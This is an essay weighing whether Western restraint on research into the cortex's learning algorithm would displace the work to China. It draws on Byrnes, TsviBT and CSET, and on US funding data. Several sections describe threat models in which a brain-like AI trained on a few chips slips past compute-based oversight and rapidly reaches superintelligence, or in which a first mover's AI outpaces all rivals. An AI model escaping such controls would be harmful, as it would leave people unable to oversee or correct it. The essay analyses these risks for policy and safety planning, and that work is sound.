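# Would Western restraint on brain-inspired AI research move the work to China?

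## Brain-inspired AI research and the ways to hold it back

Brain-inspired AI borrows from how brains are built or how they learn. Some AI safety researchers hope that one strand of this work, research into how the human cortex learns, will succeed later rather than sooner, because an AI built on the answer might need little computing power and be hard to govern. Western governments, foundations and companies fund a good deal of brain-inspired AI research and could fund less. China funds it too, and its state programmes name brain-inspired intelligence (类脑, *leinao*) as a goal. If Western funders and scientists held back, some of the work could stop, some could slow down and some could move to China, so it is useful to estimate how much of each would happen.

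### Four kinds of work with one name

The term "brain-inspired AI" is used loosely. In *China AI-Brain Research*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2020) point out that all AI is brain-inspired in one sense, since the connected units in artificial neural networks were based on a simplified picture of neurons. They distinguish "weak" brain-inspired AI, which aims to do things brains can do (such as telling an object from its background) whether or not the method resembles the brain's, from "strong" brain-inspired AI, which tries to write down what neurons compute and run that on a computer. The term covers four quite different research efforts, and the case for restraint is much narrower than the term suggests.

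Researchers searching for the cortical learning algorithm are trying to find the rules by which the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns from experience. Nobody has fully worked them out. The cortex has a fairly similar structure throughout, so many neuroscientists suspect that one general procedure does most of the learning, for vision and language alike. Hannas and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias, from his time at Baylor College of Medicine, as wanting to take "the principles and canonical algorithms we learn from cortical circuits" and build the next generation of artificial networks on them.

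Innate drives are the mostly inborn signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem that set what an animal wants. In Asterisk, the neurotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone adopts a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem that can learn almost anything and a steering subsystem that determines what it learns. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard works on the steering subsystem and has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

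Engineers who build spiking neural networks and neuromorphic chips mostly want efficiency. A spiking network's units send brief pulses, as neurons do, instead of continuous values, and a neuromorphic chip imitates the brain's layout in analog or part-analog circuits. The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly twice as much as an LED bulb, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. The magazine also cites a team led by Srikanth Ramaswamy at Newcastle University, which found in 2024 that a network learned better when its artificial neurons fired at different rates.

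Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain and sometimes send signals back. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) describes a small pilot study in which Nanthia Suthana and colleagues programmed implants in people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder to recognise fear-related activity in the amygdala and respond with targeted stimulation.

The argument for restraint applies only to the cortical learning algorithm. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) wants neuroscientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first and the cortex second, "ideally with a very long gap between them", so that whoever builds an AI on the brain's learning rules also knows how to give it something like compassion. He thinks the field is doing the reverse. He says almost all of the best researchers with a knack for algorithms study the cortex, striatum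 and cerebellum, and look at the hypothalamus and brainstem only where these connect directly to the learning machinery. This is his impression of a large literature rather than a count. If it is even roughly right, restraint would affect a small group of people whom a company or a foreign institute would very much like to hire.

The line is hard to draw in practice. In connectomics, the mapping of the connections between neurons, a laboratory can use the same microscopes to study the cortex or the hypothalamus. Byrnes still favours the technique. He argues that a wiring map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has already learned (in AI terms, the trained parameters) and gives only indirect hints of the learning algorithm. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, so a map of them shows much more of what researchers need. *A case that whole brain emulation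 research is net harmful*, an essay against efforts to copy whole brains into software, also tentatively makes an exception for connectomics that does not try to reverse-engineer the learning algorithm. Laboratories have so far mapped mostly the wrong part of the brain for this purpose. Marblestone and Payne observe in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the existing cubic-millimetre reconstructions come from cortex, and that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal.

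A funder who wanted to hold back only the cortical work would therefore have to judge proposals by brain region and research question, since technique is a poor guide. Even then, some projects would be hard to classify. Hannas and colleagues expect spiking networks and neuromorphic chips to form part of any faithful imitation of the cortex, so a group that starts out trying to save electricity may end up testing learning rules. Research that follows a drive far enough also reaches the machinery that restraint is meant to leave unexplained. In Byrnes's theory, drives connect to learned ideas such as "friend" through circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which he expects to find mainly in the striatum, part of the learning subsystem.

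### Withholding money and withholding results

Unilateral restraint means holding back funding or publication in one country or bloc without a matching commitment from others. Restricting funding affects different people than restricting publication does.

One way to hold back this research is to deny it funding. At the end of August 2026, the BRAIN Initiative, a US federal programme for brain research and the tools it needs, advertised awards of around $1 million a year for teams of three to six investigators. The teams must coordinate closely and share what they have, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). If the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs the programme, turned down every application aimed at the cortex's learning rules, the senior investigators would probably keep their university posts. They would lose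 the postdocs, students, equipment and animals that the grant pays for, and they would apply elsewhere, shrink the project or describe it differently, as scientists usually do when a grant fails. Some would change subject. Byrnes would consider that the best result, since a group that can analyse cortical circuits can presumably learn to analyse hypothalamic ones.

The refused grant does not change anyone's budget abroad, and its indirect effects there pull in opposite directions. Foreign laboratories would have fewer new datasets and papers to build on, and fewer students would come home from Western laboratories with the latest methods. But foreign laboratories would also face less competition for the discovery and could recruit underemployed specialists.

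When researchers withhold publication, the work continues at home, but only the team that made the discovery and the people it tells have the result. A paper withheld to keep it from a laboratory in Shanghai is also unavailable to other researchers in the team's own country. A scientist can choose to withhold a result, a funder can make secrecy a condition of a grant, and a company can impose it on staff for ordinary commercial reasons. The secrecy lasts until another group finds the same thing or someone discloses it.

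For academics, a publication rule would have much the same effect over several years as a funding cut. Universities hire and promote on publications, so doctoral students who could not publish on cortical learning would have a strong reason to pick another topic, and the field would shrink. Neither measure would restrict work already published. Byrnes estimates that there are "probably hundreds of thousands" of papers on how the cortex is structured, and any laboratory in the world can read them. Restraint can only slow the addition of new ones. How much this matters depends on whether the missing insight needs new experiments or a better interpretation of old ones.

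### Three ways for the work to go elsewhere

Displacement happens when a restriction stops research and someone else does it instead, in another country or in a private firm. It can happen in three ways, and each requires different evidence to establish. People who predict displacement often picture only a project closing in Boston and reopening in Beijing.

Researchers can emigrate, taking with them skills and unfinished ideas that no paper contains, so this kind of transfer moves the most knowledge per person. It is also the easiest to count, because careers can be traced through public records. A researcher who wants to move needs a job opening and a visa, and may have to uproot a family. China is only one possible destination, and if the United States alone held back, many would find it easier to move to Europe or Canada.

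Foreign groups can expand even if no Western scientist moves abroad. This counts as displacement only if a foreign funder spends money it would not otherwise have spent, or a foreign laboratory takes up a question it would otherwise have left alone. A Chinese project that would have gone ahead anyway does not count, however large it is. This makes displacement through foreign expansion difficult to measure. The growth of China's programme is visible, but the share of it caused by a Western decision to hold back research is not, and no such decision has been made so far.

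Private firms can also take over the work, perhaps in the same city. AI companies have drawn on neuroscience before. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system used ideas from dopamine-based learning and from the way the hippocampus replays past experience, as Marblestone recounts in Asterisk, although by around 2020 many in the industry had concluded that computing power and data beat ideas from the brain. Researchers move between companies and universities easily enough. Leo Kozachkov, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, was leaving IBM Research to start a computational neuroscience laboratory at Brown University, and researchers can also move from universities to companies. A takeover by firms need not help China, but it could still defeat the purpose of restraint, which was to delay the discovery. A company that finds the algorithm also has less reason than a university to disclose it.

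Two quantities make the question more exact. The leakage rate is the share of the research given up in one place that is taken up elsewhere. The dependence rate is the amount of research that others lose, per unit given up, because they have less published work to build on. If the West gives up an amount *R*, with a leakage rate *l* and a dependence rate *d*, the world total falls by

*R* × (1 − *l* + *d*).

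Suppose, with invented numbers, that the West gives up 100 projects, others take up 30 of them, and others also drop 20 of their own because there is less published research to build on. The world then has 90 fewer projects. If all of the gain and all of the loss fell in China, China would be running 10 more than before. Critics could then truthfully say that restraint had moved work to China, even though it had also slowed the field, as supporters would argue. The total rises only if leakage exceeds one plus the dependence rate, that is, if others take up more projects than the West gave up and they themselves dropped combined.

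The formula wrongly treats projects as interchangeable. Safety researchers worry about how soon one discovery will be made, and a single good laboratory in the right place could hasten it more than fifty ordinary ones could.

### Who pays for the work now

The US BRAIN Initiative publishes the clearest funding accounts. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, Congress funds it through the regular budgets of ten NIH institutes and centres and through a supplement under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different amount for each year in advance.

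| Fiscal year | Regular budgets ($m) | Cures Act ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The 2026 figures come from The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill*, which described the bill while it was pending. Congress passed it in early February 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

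The programme's funding fell by 53 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Congress had cut $238 million from the regular budgets in the year the supplement rose sharply, and did not restore it when the supplement fell. NIH does not cite worries about AI in its explanation, but the cut was probably deeper than any a funder would make by refusing only proposals on cortical learning.

BRAIN's funding may drop again. The Cures Act supplement ended with fiscal year 2026, and House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Summary* confirms that the House bill for 2027 does not renew it. If regular budgets stay unchanged, BRAIN would have about $234 million. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reported that 150 organisations asked for $468 million. Congress has not yet decided. The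 stopgap law that keeps the agencies running expires on 11 December 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

None of these sums is a budget for NeuroAI, the research field that uses neuroscience and AI to advance each other. The NIH BRAIN Initiative lists its priorities as training for young investigators, an atlas of brain cell types, wiring maps, tools for reaching particular kinds of cell, and a programme on how the brain controls behaviour. The list does not name the cortical learning algorithm, though individual grants surely bear on it. Restraint at BRAIN could therefore have withdrawn at most the $429 million in 2026, and probably far less.

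Other American public funding is scattered. The National Science Foundation funds cognitive science among many other fields, but The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026) reported in August that the foundation's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences had issued no new calls for proposals and had not replaced departing programme officers. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, has funded brain-inspired AI research through MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), which reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex.

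Europe's biggest programme was the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, much of it paid by the European Union. A good part of the money went to simulation, data platforms and neuromorphic computers, which the proposed restraint would not cover. The project's digital platform, EBRAINS, continues on a smaller scale.

Foundations matter out of proportion to their budgets because they can change course without a vote in Congress. Montojo, who heads the Dana Foundation, supported the BRAIN Initiative as a private partner there and earlier at the Kavli Foundation. The Allen Institute in Seattle took part in MICrONS, and the Flatiron Institute in New York employs computational neuroscientists. Private money also supports safety research. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, introduces Byrnes as a researcher at the Astera Institute, a private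 foundation. Company spending is the hardest to track because a firm can fund a small neuroscience group from a large AI budget without reporting it separately.

No Western government appears to restrict research on the cortical learning algorithm today, either by law or through grant conditions. The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research. American policy leans towards disclosure, and the NIH BRAIN Initiative lists "open" neuroscience among the things central to its projects.

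## The case for Western restraint even without China

The argument for slowing research on the cortex would be much the same if China did no neuroscience. It starts from a forecast, and *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the fullest version. Byrnes expects that language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. He thinks an AI that runs the same kind of learning algorithm as the human brain eventually will, and that it will soon go on to superintelligence, working things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI safety and governance see language models as the likelier route to AGI.

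### A simple algorithm on cheap hardware

Byrnes cites the human cortex as evidence that a better algorithm exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it starts life as a roughly uniform learning machine with almost nothing in it. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a small genome, and they changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", a fairly short set of learning rules that language models lack.

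Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers of the cortex do, and the simulations built on them are toy models. Byrnes takes this as a sign that nobody has the answer yet, because anyone with a correct and complete theory could turn it into a program that does what the cortex does.

Byrnes guesses that such a program could match a person in ability and speed on something like one consumer gaming graphics card, and could also learn from scratch on it. In practice he expects researchers to use around ten H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation that developers spent on language models in 2022. He bases the comparison on GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so his estimate is something like 2 × 10²². These figures are reasonably consistent. An H100 performs very roughly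 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten at full speed would need a little over three weeks, and Byrnes expects training from "birth" to adult level to take perhaps two weeks. One commenter on his post priced a run of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000 in 2025, which would put Byrnes's run at around $13,000.

The numbers are consistent with each other but could still be wrong, because they depend on his opinions about which computations the brain performs and how. Other people who have thought about the question disagree with him by large factors.

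If Byrnes is even roughly right, the usual plans for controlling advanced AI would fail. Most of them rely on its need for enormous data centres, which governments can find, inspect and license. Byrnes thinks that once the algorithm is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world will probably be able to train a superintelligence. No government could keep track of every set of ten chips. Only the algorithm would be scarce, and nobody could withdraw it after publication. Holding back research could therefore do the most good before the algorithm is discovered.

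### How little time might follow the discovery

Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence will take very little research, and he guesses between zero and 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about the near future of language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI could go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in two years at most, and he doesn't rule out this happening within a single training run.

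Byrnes's main reason is that a brain-like AI would not learn as language models do. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but gives them little to imitate beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but little more is needed to take it far beyond the best human. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would keep the system from superintelligence but still let it learn language and do useful intellectual work. If researchers got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would be much easier to use once somebody understood the brain in outline.

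Language model algorithms seem to have improved through a series of small gains over many years, which looks like a counterexample. In a note he added in July 2026, Byrnes calls this account somewhat misleading. He argues that, to the extent it is true, the gains came from features of language models, above all their reliance on data and computing power, that a brain-like AI would not share.

On this view, a warning would come too late to be much use. A group that had the algorithm could slow down only if it kept the secret well and had a long lead, and Byrnes thinks that would gain months at best. The secrecy would also shut out most of the researchers who could help make the system safe. He expects the new kind of AI in "probably 5 to 25 years" from mid-2025, or between 2030 and 2050, so nearly all the time to prepare comes before the discovery.

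Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to this part of the argument in the comments. He expects the first brain-like systems to be inefficient versions of the final one that need far more hardware. He thinks somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also reads the history of Go differently. He estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled human to strongly superhuman play, and notes that chess and Go programs took years to pass through the human range. He gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built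 powerful AI.

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation of human data, which would produce useful results earlier and make progress more gradual. Byrnes answered that imitation would probably hinder a brain-like learner, just as someone who repeated whatever she heard would understand less than someone who asked what it meant. Neither has experimental evidence. If Greenblatt is right, developers would still need large clusters, which governments could control, for a year or more after the discovery, so keeping the idea from spreading would be less urgent. A version that needs little compute would still arrive later.

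### What Byrnes proposes

Byrnes wants the innate drives worked out before the cortex. In his 2023 essay on connectomics, he also asked whether it would be better to work out the cortex later, regardless of progress on the drives. Delay makes it more likely that some other kind of AI will arrive first, which he doesn't count for or against it. It also gives the rest of the world time to change, for instance in computer security or relations between the great powers, but he can't tell whether those changes would help. He favors a later date because it allows more time for alignment research, the effort to give AI systems aims that people can live with.

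Research on the drives needs that time because it is the harder job. Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own task, such as keeping track of loneliness. He says a handful of specialised laboratories characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries. A wiring map would not explain the groups by itself, but it could show which ones to study more closely.

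Although his forecast is alarming, his policy proposals are modest. He thinks it would be better, other things equal, if AGI came later, and he writes that he "desperately" hopes the people trying to work out the cortex will keep failing until there is a better plan for safety. But he has not called for a ban on their research, or for Western governments to stop funding it. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate researchers who play with toy models and post the results online that he calls the subject a waste of time, "even if it were a good idea all-things-considered". He recalls that the United States once put export controls on an algorithm, but that it spread anyway and the courts struck the controls down.

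He does support more safety research, more public explanation of the danger, and a few measures he expects to help slightly, such as a government statement that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. He is wary of campaigns to pause AI that focus on language models, because researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can agree with the campaigners and present their own work as the safe alternative. He thinks most of these researchers sincerely believe this.

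A plan for Western funders to reject grant applications for research on cortical learning therefore goes further than Byrnes has. It fits his preference for a later date and avoids his main complaint about regulation, since a foundation can refuse an application without a new law. It is unclear whether he would support it.

### Could the algorithm have gone unnoticed?

Many people should have looked for an algorithm this valuable, so the fact that nobody has found it could mean it doesn't exist. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly, years after someone could have invented them. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

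Another of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize that was still unsolved when he wrote. He argues that people can fail to solve a problem for a long time even if its solution looks elegant in hindsight. He also predicts that AI of the present kind will help find the new algorithm no more than search engines and programming tools do. If that prediction is wrong, AI may find what human neuroscientists missed, perhaps in papers that are already public. Refusing to fund the neuroscientists would then delay the discovery less than he supposes.

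His best answer is the cortex itself, which obviously learns by some algorithm. But AI developers may already know that algorithm. One commenter thinks they have found most of it, and cites Beren Millidge, who knows both neuroscience and machine learning, for the view that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most language models, perform about as well as it does but no better, even though designs such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba differ a good deal in structure. The commenter argues that some shared bottleneck must therefore limit them all, and that most of the gains must come from scale.

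Another reader replied that the bottleneck could lie in the approach that all these designs share. Byrnes did not respond to that point in the exchange, but his post contains a partial answer. In a 2020 study of how performance grows with scale, transformers and an older design called the LSTM followed different curves, so changing the design can alter how much a developer gets from the same computation. Both pieces of evidence are limited. Developers train all of these designs in much the same way, by adjusting numerical weights to reduce errors in predicting text, and the objector accepts that brains can't use the standard method for that. Similar results among these designs are therefore little evidence about a different way of learning. The gap between LSTMs and transformers also doesn't come close to showing that a thousandfold saving is possible.

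A reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a set of structures below the cortex, raised a doubt that matters more for restraint. This reader thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, building a predictive model of the world, and that language models lack the parts underneath. If so, research that Byrnes considers fairly safe might supply the missing piece. How much this would undermine his scheme depends on which part is missing. He already counts the striatum, the largest part of the basal ganglia, as learning machinery. A discovery there would only confirm that researchers should leave it until later, but one in the hypothalamus would reverse his order. Replying to someone else, Byrnes wrote that the brain's other components are either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to the people who build them.

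### Partial copies of a brain

Several readers asked Byrnes why a half-understood brain algorithm wouldn't be half as useful. One argued that evolution built the brain in small steps, each of which must have been useful by itself. Byrnes replied that an incomplete version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so it would look unimpressive until it was almost finished. Another reader compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

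The 2026 essay against whole brain emulation centers on the same question. Its author, who posted it on the discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum as TsviBT, defines an emulation as a program that behaves truly as a human would, even over long periods. Some safety researchers like the idea because an emulated person would start out with human values. TsviBT agrees that a finished emulation would be worth having, since the emulated person could become more intelligent and help protect everyone else from dangerous AI, but objects to what researchers would have to build along the way.

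Some parts and processes of the brain are much easier to record and model than others. Researchers would therefore produce a long series of partial emulations, each reproducing something that makes brains powerful. One example would be an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. AI developers could copy any of these many times, train the copies with ordinary machine-learning methods and add them to their own systems, without emulating a whole person. TsviBT concludes that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be harmful, and that the benefit comes only near the end.

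The end goal of this research is a long way off. In March 2026, after the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly looking for banana, many social media posts claimed that scientists had uploaded a fruit fly. Zeleznikow-Johnston rejected the claims in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*.

Filling gaps in the data makes matters worse. When a project lacks data on some mechanism in the brain, the obvious solution is to train a substitute that gives the right results, but each substitute makes the program more capable and less human. TsviBT imagines an emulation that resembles its original for 30 seconds and then slowly drifts away, because it learns by rules that no human brain uses. A team could copy only the fast electrical activity of neurons and leave out the slow changes by which they learn. That would be safer, but a mind that can't form new memories or concepts would be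 about as useful as a language model. A single secret project that completed an emulation without a leak would also avoid the problem, though TsviBT finds it hard to believe that anyone could keep such a large project secret for so many years.

It is uncertain how readily AI developers would copy parts of the brain. TsviBT suspects that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have worked out. That is plausible, but it leaves the central prediction with hardly any track record. The prediction relies instead on a comparison with AI safety research, which TsviBT believes sped up AI without making it safe. If Byrnes is right that parts of the brain add little to existing systems, most of the danger would come late in an emulation project, when someone had a nearly complete account of how the cortex learns.

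Byrnes mostly agrees with the essay, though he calls his view of emulation projects a weakly held guess. He worries less about copying a brain without understanding it, because he thinks that is impractical. He notes that the fastest computer available can't simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 game Pong in real time. He also thinks a whole-brain map would reveal little about a patch of cortex beyond what some laboratory had already measured on a small grant.

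TsviBT also argues that one more team can do harm even if others will do the research anyway. Others are certainly trying, including Flourish, a start-up that raised $500 million according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The risk is greater if the additional team is gifted and attempts something few others believe in, because it might get surprisingly far before it stalls. Even if the team has good intentions, less careful people could use its results. TsviBT makes an exception for the case where another group has already found the dangerous algorithms but has not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project might then add little to the risk, and racing to finish it might be worthwhile.

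This is a good reply to a scientist who thinks that one more project makes no difference, but it doesn't address displacement, where a rival takes on the project because the scientist gave it up. To answer that, TsviBT would need restraint to spread, and he is more hopeful than Byrnes that it could. He thinks a treaty, professional and academic norms, social stigma and public opinion could together delay AGI considerably, partly by making researchers afraid to share such ideas and guilty about working on them. Byrnes considers that extremely unlikely. He points out that it is still legal everywhere to do basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap.

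### What a delay would be for

Suppose Western restraint delays the discovery by a few years and a Chinese laboratory then makes it. The delay would still have had some value if people had learned in the meantime how to make such an AI safe and that laboratory could use what they learned.

Byrnes's account gives some reason to think Western restraint could be worthwhile even if China does not join it. He most wants to know how a brain computes its rewards, so that developers can give an AI something like compassion. They don't need this knowledge to make the system powerful, and he says almost everyone in the relevant fields ignores the question. The race to build AGI will not produce the answer as a by-product, so somebody has to work on it deliberately. Because the knowledge isn't needed to make AI powerful, researchers can publish most of it without bringing AGI much closer. Chinese laboratories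 could then read the same papers as Western ones. The benefit would depend on the papers being right and on the laboratories choosing to use them, but not on the West finishing first.

Much of this research has to happen in order, so extra money can't fully substitute for time. Neuroscientists need methods before they can map a human brain, and they need the map before they can interpret it and plan further experiments. Byrnes speaks of a bare-bones human wiring map around 2040, or 2050 and later if funding is poor or the technique proves difficult. Those dates fall in the later part of his range for the new AI. A five-year delay could put the map first if someone were otherwise going to find the algorithm in 2038, but the map would still be unfinished if the discovery were due in 2031.

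Delay also has a drawback, because chips keep getting cheaper. The commenter who priced a training run at $200,000 expected the same run to cost around $30,000 five years later, so more people could afford to use a later discovery. Byrnes includes cheaper chips among the changes that don't decide the question for him, and if one gaming card is enough, price was never much of a barrier. Cheaper chips would matter more if, as Greenblatt thinks, the first versions need large clusters.

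TsviBT wants a delay at least as much as Byrnes does but doubts Byrnes's plan for using it. He argues that a highly capable mind has some source of new knowledge, and that this source changes the mind deeply. Researchers therefore need to understand what keeps the mind's values in place while everything else changes, a problem he calls reflective stability. He suspects that work on rewards is safe to publish largely because it avoids the core of how intelligence works, and that it will probably fail for the same reason. He puts more hope in ways to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people can work on the problem. Byrnes replies that smarter people would also get better at building dangerous AI.

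The two also differ on how much delay they would give up for progress. TsviBT, using numbers he admits are rough, would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1 per cent chance of solving alignment within ten years. Byrnes thinks only a large benefit could justify shortening the time, but he would accept a small risk of doing so for a wiring map that was likely to teach researchers something important. A funder who sided with TsviBT would hold back much more neuroscience than one who sided with Byrnes. A general cut, like the fall in the BRAIN Initiative's budget between 2023 and 2025, could easily defeat Byrnes's purpose, because it would slow the study of the drives as well as the cortex and might not change which is understood first.

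## The case that restraint would give China the lead

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang share Byrnes's doubt that language models will become AGI, but they draw almost the opposite conclusion. Both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Hannas is lead analyst. He used to be the CIA's senior expert on published material from China. Since 2020, they and various colleagues have argued that China is pursuing AGI through approaches the West neglects, including brain research, and could achieve it first. They criticize Western neglect, and deliberate restraint would worry them at least as much.

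### One bet in the West, several in China

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Western AI as a "monoculture". American and European companies have put billions of dollars into language models, leaving less room for academics who want to try other approaches. If language models fall short, the West will be badly placed to switch. The report also argues that language models have no "reasoning engine" and that developers can only patch the models' errors and fabrications one at a time. China builds language models too, but its government also funds other routes to AGI.

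Many senior Chinese scientists share these doubts. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares Chinese progress on language models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. Xu Bo and Pu Muming, who each direct a large institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wrote in 2023 that "biologically plausible learning algorithms" might improve or replace backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial networks. That is close to the research Byrnes would like delayed.

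Much of the other work has little to do with the brain. Hannas and colleagues searched for Chinese papers that mentioned both AGI and language models, and chose 24 to illustrate how Chinese scientists deal with the models' faults. Only three have "brain-inspired" in the title. Many of the rest are about prompting, adapting or testing language models, which Western laboratories routinely do. The search terms favoured such papers, so the list can't measure the size of China's brain-inspired research, but it does show how broad the term "alternative approaches" can be.

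The spending is equally uncertain. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the Chinese government's AGI spending goes to alternatives, but said that nobody has exact figures. He based his estimate on a count of funding items in government documents, without knowing the amount of each.

By the end of 2025 the emphasis had moved to robots. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a national effort to build AI that learns by acting in the physical world or a simulation of it. They still object that Americans who talk of an AGI race leave approaches based on neuroscience "to fend for themselves". But they concede that embodiment won't automatically lead to AGI, and that some of this research may just produce better robots.

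Other China specialists doubt that Beijing is aiming at AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers instead want a useful general-purpose technology. Hannas and Chang rejected one common reason for such doubts in an earlier interview with Kuo, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, saying that the Chinese and English terms for AGI are interchangeable and that both countries have "the same endgame".

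Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* takes a position between the two, calling Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The five-year plan of March 2026 calls for exploring pathways to AGI, but its executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Officials who pay for robots probably have a shrinking workforce in mind, while the scientists who want AGI describe their projects in terms that officials like. This account seems the most convincing, and most of the CSET argument still holds under it, because a laboratory can make a breakthrough its government wasn't particularly hoping for.

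### What the first mover would gain

The phrase "first-mover advantage" comes from the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, connected it with a familiar AI safety scenario in which a country with an early lead uses its AI to build better AI until nobody else can catch up. They thought that China was unlikely to reach AGI through brain-inspired research within five years, a period that ended in November 2026, but that AGI in some form was possible by the end of the decade.

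Byrnes's forecast supports a stronger version of this case than its proponents make. American export controls are meant to keep the best chips out of China. If someone could train a brain-like AI on about ten H100s, those controls would hardly matter, and China would gain more from the discovery than the United States, which already has plenty of chips. Qian thinks the chip shortage is one reason Chinese researchers like theories of AGI in which computing power isn't decisive.

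The same forecast also implies a shorter lead. A Chinese laboratory that published an algorithm that needs so little compute would have almost no advantage, and one that kept it secret might have a few months. Whether that would be enough depends on the speed of progress, which Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the idea that the race has a finish line. It argues that rivals will copy whatever the leader builds, as the Soviet Union did when it ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years. The gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to 2–3 months, even as the United States tightened its chip controls. These figures are a good reason to doubt a lasting lead in language models, where rivals can study each new release. They are weaker evidence against a lasting lead based on a secret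 algorithm that needs little hardware.

### The comparison with solar panels

In a January 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues compare China's position in AI with its rise in solar power. At the start of the century, the Chinese government decided to lead the world in solar panels. It built up a domestic industry that made the panels more efficient and mass-produced them, and China now makes at least 75 per cent of the world's supply. Hannas and colleagues suggest that a decision to invest in alternatives to language models "may repeat this success". They contrast this patience with Western companies' preference for quick profits.

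The comparison illustrates what a patient government can do with a known technology. Solar panels already existed when China began to invest, so its manufacturers knew what they were trying to make. Nobody knows what the cortical learning algorithm is, and factories can't help find it. Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, made a similar distinction at a panel discussion covered in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. He said Chinese researchers are experts at improving existing methods but still lack "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". However, he also pointed to electric cars and said that the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese.

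Solar panels may be a better guide to what would happen after the discovery. China could put an algorithm that needs little computing power into robots and factories faster than anyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also argues that China is most likely to dominate in applications, and that most advances in either country soon reach the other. But in that case China could exploit an American discovery nearly as well as its own, so paying American scientists to find the algorithm first would do little to keep China from benefiting.

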